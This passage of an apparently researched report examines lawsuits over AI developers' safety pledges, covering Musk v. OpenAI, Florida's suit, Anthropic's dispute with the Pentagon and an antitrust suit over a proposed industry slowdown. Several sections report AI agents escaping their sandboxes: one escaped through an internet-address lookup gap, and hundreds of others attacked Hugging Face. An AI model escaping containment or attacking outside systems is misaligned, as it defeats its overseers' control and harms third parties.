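In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial, and considered it uncertain whether the donations had created a trust. A three-week trial followed in spring 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

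The claims ended because they came too late, though an appeal could revive them. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was substantive, not technical, but it did not settle whether OpenAI made the promise or broke it.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove the cap on its investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that the for-profit arm dated from 2019, and the jury found that Musk had known about the conduct by 2021. The same timing problem could arise with other pledges if a company abandons them in small steps. A plaintiff can sue at the first step, with little harm to show, or wait and risk missing the deadline. State attorneys general have more time. California's, for example, has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable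 assets.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that he might struggle, because when the deadline passed was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) describes an appeal as under way, but that appeal is in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

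### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

While Musk's suit was pending, OpenAI changed its restructuring plan, but it negotiated the changes with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who never sued it. In December 2024 it had proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states, who oversee charitable assets, were reviewing the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two offices.

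On 28 October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring. In return, OpenAI undertook that:

- the nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors and could remove them;
- on safety and security questions, those directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests;
- a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could stop the release of a model, even one that met the company's own conditions for release;
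- the company would notify the attorneys general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

These undertakings are much more specific than a mission to benefit humanity. The committee's power to stop a release resembles the promise OpenAI made at Seoul, but two state officials now have grounds to act if the company abolishes the committee or ignores its orders. The officials could do much less if the committee approved every release, because the undertakings leave the judgement about safety to OpenAI's own directors. No court has yet had to interpret the undertakings.

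It is hard to say how much Musk's suit contributed. It drew attention to the restructuring and gave OpenAI another reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. But the attorneys general had more leverage, because they could have gone to court to challenge a transaction that OpenAI's investors were waiting for. OpenAI seems to have conceded more because the states might sue than because of Musk's trial.

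### Families' suits and the changes for teenagers

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a child's suicide. These suits rely less on formal pledges than on what the companies said about their products and the rules they wrote for those products.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company had presented the product as suitable for children when it was dangerous to them, and claimed negligence, defective design and deceptive practices. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court will decide whether the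 company's statements to parents were true.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claimed that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI had been negligent, and that it had cut short its safety testing to release a model before Google could. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI's published behaviour guidelines for its models had once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide, and that OpenAI had loosened this rule in 2024 and again in 2025 to keep users engaged. If a jury accepts that, OpenAI's removal of a strict rule will have given the plaintiffs better evidence than a violation of the rule would have.

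OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 reply, arguing that Adam had misused the product, that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI was at fault.

Both companies changed their products quickly, long before any judge could have ordered them to:

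| Date | Suit or other pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | On the same day, Character.AI announces new protections for minors and reminders about time spent |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | On the same day, OpenAI says it will add parental controls; it launches them on 29 September |
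| September 2025 | The FTC opens an inquiry into chatbots; Matthew Raine and Garcia testify in the Senate | On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announces a system to estimate users' ages |
| October 2025 | More families have sued Character.AI; senators propose a ban on companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

The dates suggest that the suits influenced the companies, at least in the timing of their announcements. But a company cannot design a new safety feature on the day a complaint arrives, and OpenAI said the work was already under way. By the autumn of 2025, the companies also faced regulators, legislators and a great deal of bad publicity, so it is probably impossible to separate the suits' effect on the later changes from that of everything else.

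A company being sued over a product might hesitate to improve it in case the improvement looks like an admission that the old version was unsafe. To avoid discouraging such improvements, American courts generally bar a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence. In 1974 California's supreme court made an exception for claims that a mass-produced product was defective, reasoning that a manufacturer would not risk many more injuries just to keep evidence out of one trial. The Raines bring that kind of claim, so they may be able to tell a jury about the parental controls. OpenAI introduced the controls despite that risk, which fits the court's reasoning.

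### Florida's suit and the September pause

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Orlando Weekly reported that the complaint opens with a screenshot of the words "Built with safety in mind" from ChatGPT's parental control policy, followed by the state's reply, "Not so". OpenAI could plausibly call that slogan puffery, but Florida also accuses the company of assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

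Florida sued mainly under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also brought claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It sued after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), it would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, and misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the order against misrepresentation would include a warning to users each time they log in.

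Florida argues that a state enforcing a statute that expressly provides for injunctions only has to show that it is likely to win, and need not prove irreparable harm as private plaintiffs normally must. Even so, the court may not be able to grant the order on model development. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the statute describes its injunctions as "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI has its headquarters in California.

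OpenAI announced on Friday 25 September that it had stopped training its most capable models. Florida filed the motion three days later, so the motion cannot have caused the pause. OpenAI said it stopped because, during training, an AI agent had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses, and had reached a public chatbot. The company said that training, evaluation and any use of these models with tools remained paused. Tom's Hardware counted this as OpenAI's second pause in less than three months.

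The simplest explanation for the pause is that OpenAI was responding to the escape. Florida's original suit, nearly four months old by then, might have made the company more cautious in general, but it was mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, while the pause concerned unreleased models that OpenAI could not reliably contain. OpenAI paused without a court order, which is some evidence that a developer will sometimes stop work when nobody can force it to.

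OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". In its motion, Florida asks for an independent third party to make that decision. OpenAI can argue that an injunction is unnecessary because training has stopped, but courts are often reluctant to accept this argument from a defendant that remains free to start again. Pusateri also said that governments should set safety standards for the whole industry, not for one company.

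The only known ruling so far is procedural. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, and Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back because the company had clearly failed to meet the requirements for federal jurisdiction. No ruling on the injunction appears to have been reported.

### Eight more states and four nonprofits

On 14 October 2026 at least eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that all the suits rely on consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others while seeming compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

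OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said the version for teenagers reduces exposure to material about self-harm, eating disorders and violence, and that outside experts review its policies. These statements are specific enough for the states to test, unlike "Built with safety in mind". There is no sign that any of the eight courts has ruled yet, or that OpenAI has changed a product in response to these suits.

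The states may not need a ruling. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children, settling claims by nearly every state over social media and ending a trial. The measures bound only Meta, which then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has accepted a costly duty has an interest in its competitors accepting it too. If OpenAI settled on similar terms, some of its voluntary protections would become binding, as Facebook's privacy promises did, and it might strongly support common rules.

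Four nonprofits went further in a suit filed on 12 November 2026, arguing that no industry may regulate itself in this way. The states mostly accuse OpenAI of misleading people, which a developer can avoid by making its statements accurate. A developer could not answer the nonprofits that way, because even a pledge it kept perfectly would be a rule it had written for itself. But American law does not generally forbid companies to set their own safety standards, so the nonprofits will need a specific legal duty to rely on. The suit is three weeks old, and no judge appears to have ruled on it.

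### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about a commitment the company wanted to keep. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see directly how the department used the model.

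In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

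Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers that might sabotage or compromise its systems. The department used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results.

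In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a statute aimed at adversaries. Anthropic's security clearances counted in its favour, as did the department's continued negotiations with it after calling it a threat.

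The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the other view of the second statute. It had refused in April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that its motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

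The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. Lin's explanation better explains the first orders, which went far beyond replacing a supplier. But the refusal clearly started the dispute, and even Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to argue for its limits much more than the limits themselves. She stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it wanted.

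Both rulings are in effect for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the FASCSA designation as binding, because the California injunction does not block it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely, because the full court had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

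The case shows that a developer can run legal risks by keeping a commitment as well as by breaking it, which neither of the two main hypotheses about litigation covers. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm because the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A smaller developer might not have been able to afford the litigation. Customers can also turn to competitors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

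### Whether candour becomes a liability

Florida based much of its September motion on warnings from OpenAI's own people. Five days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that they could keep them under human control. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had said that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control very soon, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had called for broader interventions. The state's lawyers wrote that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", and that the attorney general was answering their cry for help.

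A plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own candid statements as evidence against it, including private writing. At Musk's trial, his lawyer questioned Brockman about a journal entry from OpenAI's early years, which said that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's public statements against it, citing in a memorandum the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust it.

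It is less clear that this makes developers less candid. Altman, Christiano and Pachocki gave these warnings while OpenAI was defending Florida's suit, as it had been since June, and in September the company also published six reports about its models misbehaving. The suit may even have encouraged disclosure, because Florida accused the company of hiding risks. An executive who says nothing about a danger can look worse in court than one who warned about it, particularly if internal documents show that the company knew.

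Developers have other reasons to speak about AI's dangers. OpenAI wants rules that bind its competitors, and it is hard to ask for them without describing the danger. Companies that sell shares to the public have a legal interest in disclosing serious risks, and Anthropic's filing for its share offering reportedly warns that AI may threaten humanity's existence.

However, Florida quoted only statements made before the motion, so they cannot show how executives behave once a state has used their warnings this way. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers became more guarded after 28 September. A good test would examine whether OpenAI's publications changed more after that date than those of developers Florida had not sued, though it would miss the most likely effect, which is that employees stop writing down their doubts.

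The California ruling for Anthropic contains some evidence of a chilling effect, but from government action rather than a lawsuit. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies told the court that the government's measures threatened professional debate about the risks of AI. The government had cut off the company's business without a hearing, which is far more frightening than a lawsuit that the company can contest.

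OpenAI could also reduce its legal risk by dropping its reassurances and keeping its warnings, because Florida's deception claim depends on the contrast between the two. The public would lose very little if "Built with safety in mind" disappeared. It would lose more if cautious lawyers also led companies to withhold test results or specific statements about safeguards, which outsiders need to judge whether companies are keeping their pledges.

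### How many courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether an AI developer broke a safety pledge. In the suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, judges have ruled that Musk sued too late, that Garcia's case could proceed and that Florida's belongs in a state court. The two courts in Anthropic's case ruled on the government's actions, and nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Musk's trial came closest. The jury heard three weeks of evidence about OpenAI's founding promise but did not have to decide whether the company had kept it.

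## Court records: the antitrust suit over a joint slowdown

A developer that decides by itself to train its next model more slowly breaks no antitrust law, but it may break the law if it and its competitors promise each other to slow down. The two cases differ because customers who want faster progress can leave a company that slows down alone, so that company has to weigh its caution against the business it might lose. If all the leading companies agree to slow down, those customers have no faster competitor to switch to.

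Four chatbot subscribers made this argument in September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). They object to a safety promise that the companies might keep, whereas Florida and the Raines accuse OpenAI of falling short of what it told the public.

### The essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its most advanced models until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives his two main reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which shortened the time between generations of models. The second was that in July about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, had escaped their test environment, and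 hundreds of them had then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on development. For example, a model that could hack at a certain level would have to pass specified tests before its developer took it further. The limits could also cover computing power and the use of AI to improve AI.
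3. Democratic and undemocratic governments would agree on limits that inspectors could verify.

Only the second step requires competitors to make a deal, and Amodei knew this was legally difficult. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

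Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces Altman's post, in which he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the three men endorsed "variations" of the proposal. That could help the defendants, because people who support different versions of a plan may not have agreed on anything specific.

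### What the subscribers allege

The subscribers sued six days later, on 18 September, in the federal court for Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) calls the case *Buist v. Anthropic* and notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

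The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they call the joint slowdown a "shortcut" that lets the companies avoid individual accountability. The plaintiffs do not argue that AI is safe, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

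This distinction follows the law closely, but a statement that the plaintiffs cite makes it look less practical. In July 2026, senior staff at several AI companies said that competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs use the statement to show that coordination began months before the essay. If the staff were right, though, no company would choose the kind of slowdown that the plaintiffs accept.

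The companies did not comment on the suit in its first few days. SpaceXAI has since asked the court to separate it from the other defendants and send the claims against it to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide them instead of a judge. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs opposed the request on 27 October. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the request or on whether the claims are valid appears to have been reported.

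### Whether the companies made an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The plaintiffs must therefore prove that the companies made an agreement, meaning that they committed themselves to a common plan. The agreement can be unwritten, and it can be public. Competitors that watch one another and independently reach the same decision have not made an agreement.

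Altman's "I agree with Dario" could mean either that he shared an opinion or that he accepted a deal. The only definite promise in that post was to admit evaluators, which doesn't slow anything down by itself. The defendants can argue that four executives publicly expressed the same worry and that each remained free to respond as he chose.

The plaintiffs' most useful precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum admission price for their films, and the distributors adopted most of what he asked for. Although there was no direct evidence that they had discussed the plan with one another, the Supreme Court found an agreement because each distributor knew that the plan depended on joint action and took part in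 it. Amodei likewise addressed a plan to his competitors in public, and they answered in public. But nobody has shown that any AI company slowed down because of the essay, whereas the distributors did change their terms.

An agreement made in public can still be unlawful, but courts are cautious about treating public statements as evidence of an agreement, since companies have good reasons to talk to investors and customers. Two rulings from the same week in September 2026 suggest what the subscribers' case lacks. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers' Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes a suit against twelve makers of containerboard, the material for cardboard boxes. The judge found it plausible that they had coordinated six of seven rounds of price increases, partly because they had made public announcements close together before the increases.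 In the first round, they allegedly raised prices by $50 a ton on the same day, after two and a half years without an increase.

Buyers of cement additives were less successful, and a judge dismissed their price-fixing suit. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026) reports that they had evidence of talks between executives in France, but no direct evidence of a conspiracy covering the United States and no evidence of parallel price increases by the American defendants.

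The subscribers can point to the closely timed announcements, but they sued too soon for any parallel slowdown to have occurred, so they have to persuade the judge that the replies to Amodei are direct evidence of an agreement. That is possible, because an agreement can violate section 1 before anyone acts on it, but their case would depend heavily on a few social media posts.

The plaintiffs could later point to OpenAI's pause in training on 25 September and Anthropic's delay in November as parallel conduct. OpenAI had its own obvious reason to pause, since one of its agents had just escaped. If a court treated such pauses as evidence of a conspiracy, a company that found a danger in its models would take a legal risk by pausing soon after a competitor did. Developers would then have a reason to avoid even the independent caution that the plaintiffs say they accept.

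A proposal that nobody accepts can also be illegal, although only the FTC can act on that basis. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used a conference call with stock analysts to tell its only competitor how the two companies could end a price war.

### Whether a joint slowdown would be illegal

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court must decide whether it restrains trade unreasonably. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose or effects, which is called the per se rule. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

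Holland & Knight consider this choice decisive. Courts usually apply the per se rule when competitors simply agree to produce less, and Holland & Knight doubt that any safety justification would save a pacing agreement judged under that rule. The wording would matter a great deal, because a promise to slow development collectively looks like a limit on output, while a plan to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, does not.

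Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to argue that slowing down is safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had an ethics rule that forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, and that people could die in badly designed buildings as a result. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, that many products can be dangerous, and that anyone wanting an exception for them should ask Congress. The rule of reason covers arguments about whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but the association was arguing that competition itself was harmful.

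Amodei's case for pacing is similar, because he thinks competition is pushing developers to move faster than is safe. An AI company could offer much stronger evidence of danger than the engineers did, but that might not help, since the Court objected to this kind of argument however strong the evidence.

The government has also challenged cooperation that an industry presented as good for public health. In 1955 the big American carmakers agreed to share their patents on smog-control equipment, supposedly to get cleaner cars on the road sooner. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued four of them and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on dates they had all accepted. The companies settled that autumn without admitting the allegations. The resulting court decree barred them from jointly delaying such equipment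 and required them to license their existing patents free of charge.

The smog decree is weak precedent because no court decided whether the allegations were true. The carmakers also allegedly delayed a safety device, whereas AI companies in a joint slowdown would be delaying the dangerous product itself. The case is more relevant to joint standards for AI safeguards. If the companies agreed that nobody would add a safeguard until all of them were ready, the most careful developer would have to wait for the rest.

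A recent antitrust suit over the delay of a technology failed. Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit* reports that a federal judge dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had conspired for decades to hold back renewable energy. Michigan, however, had no same-day public statements from the companies' chief executives endorsing a slowdown.

### The companies' best defence

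Competitors often agree on product standards, such as how much heat a cable must withstand, and courts usually judge these agreements under the rule of reason because standards can help buyers. Some of Amodei's proposals would fit this description. If models had to pass certain tests before release, a developer that learned to pass the tests sooner could release sooner, so the companies would still compete, partly on safety. A limit on computing power would be much harder to defend as a standard because it would hold back a safe model as much as a dangerous one.

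The companies would still have to explain why *Engineers* doesn't defeat them. They could say that buyers cannot tell whether a model is safe, so a common standard makes the market work better. The Supreme Court took a similar argument seriously in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). It held that a court needed to look more closely at dentists' advertising restrictions before condemning them, since patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work. The argument is good for defects that hurt customers, but much weaker for the dangers that worry Amodei most, which would fall largely on people who never bought anything from an AI company. Courts applying the rule of reason look mainly at benefits within the market, so they may not count preventing harm to people outside it.

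The companies also have a strong defence for the parts of their statements that asked for legislation. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways could campaign together for laws that would hurt trucking companies, because antitrust law does not punish people for petitioning the government. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei as writing that regulation covering all the leading US developers would be "the most effective method of pacing".

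That protection does not cover competitors who begin the restraint before the government acts. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had refused new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were trying to influence the government and said better pay would improve representation, but the Court held their boycott illegal per se. AI companies can therefore ask Congress together for a slowdown, but they cannot safely begin one together while they wait. This is why Altman's remark about not needing an exemption helps the plaintiffs. In context, he may have meant only that OpenAI could start admitting evaluators, which it could lawfully do on its own.

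### What a subscriber must have lost

Private plaintiffs seeking damages must show that the violation injured their business or property, and that the injury came from reduced competition. The Supreme Court has accepted since 1979 that a consumer who overpays suffers such an injury. The subscribers buy directly from the companies they are suing, which avoids a rule that prevents most indirect buyers from recovering federal damages. If they win, the law triples their damages, so a small loss per subscriber could add up to a very large award across millions of people.

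Proving the loss may be the hardest part of the case. The subscribers say a slowdown gives them less for the same fee, so they need to compare the models they received with the better ones they would otherwise have had. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Development could have been faster still without an agreement, but the subscribers would find it difficult to prove by how much.

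An injunction would be more realistic than damages, because it requires only a threat of loss. A court could forbid the companies to coordinate their pace of development without finding that any customer had yet been given a worse chatbot.

### A waiver and the alternatives

Companies can reduce the risk without new legislation by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2000 the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to share information about cyber threats, much like AI companies sharing reports of dangerous behaviour in their models. But the letters do not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so a letter would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

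Another option is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. A joint laboratory for safety research could qualify, but a pacing agreement probably could not, because the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project.

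Congress extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body needs open and balanced procedures and a way to appeal its decisions. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could be designed to meet those conditions. The extension protects the standards body but not the companies that take part.

A waiver of the kind Amodei requested could go further, but a government promise not to prosecute would not be enough, since customers could still sue. Congress would normally have to pass an exemption, though Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might serve instead. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.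 Using it for AI would require a willing administration, and President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down.

Amodei has little support in Washington on this point. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. The American Conservative calls pacing a cartel that would benefit established companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has similarly warned that companies could use regulation as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

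These objections are strongest against a broad exemption. A narrower waiver for "safety conversations" could let companies compare test results and discuss common thresholds without letting them limit what anyone builds. But it would leave agreed limits on development, the most ambitious part of Amodei's second step, as legally exposed as before.

### Whether the suit changed what the companies did

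The suit did not stop the companies from making joint commitments, since all four defendants signed the White House accord eleven days after it began. None of the commitments described in Business Standard's *US AI accord* requires a slowdown. That could reflect antitrust caution, but Trump also signed the accord and opposes a slowdown, so the absence of such a commitment is weak evidence of the suit's effect.

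On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which announced a delay by Anthropic alone. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and its models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches human intentions). He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He would extend the delay if progress on safety was not good enough by January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable.

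The subscribers say they accept a slowdown by a single company, but that does not show that their suit caused Anthropic's delay. Anthropic had made the decision at least a month before Amodei announced it. Tech Trenches points out that the company's share offering documents, filed on 26 October, already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect model weights from theft. It also objects that no outsider can check the original schedule, but accepts that the delay was probably real because a false statement in those documents would be legally risky.

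The delay is also weak evidence against the claim that no company can risk slowing down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interpreted the same documents to mean that Anthropic would not pace frontier development by itself, apart from admitting evaluators. Six weeks may be about the longest delay Anthropic thinks it can accept. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

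He wants legislation for anything longer. The second essay asks Congress to require independent testing, block the training or release of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, and make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued for negligence.

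Antitrust law seems to have influenced Amodei before anyone sued, since he asked for a waiver in the first essay. The suit has had little visible effect so far. That could change if the judge lets it proceed to discovery. The plaintiffs could then demand the messages the four companies exchanged about pacing, and executives might become reluctant to discuss safety with competitors at all.

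## The wording of the pledges: what changed as they gained legal weight

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked a lawsuit only if someone could tie the breach to a more general duty, such as honesty towards customers. On 1 January 2026, California made the breach itself illegal. New York will do the same on 1 January 2027, and the European Union reaches a similar result through a code of practice that most leading developers have signed. If companies promise less because their pledges carry legal weight, the change should be visible in successive versions of their frameworks, which they publish with dates and often with lists of changes.

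### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

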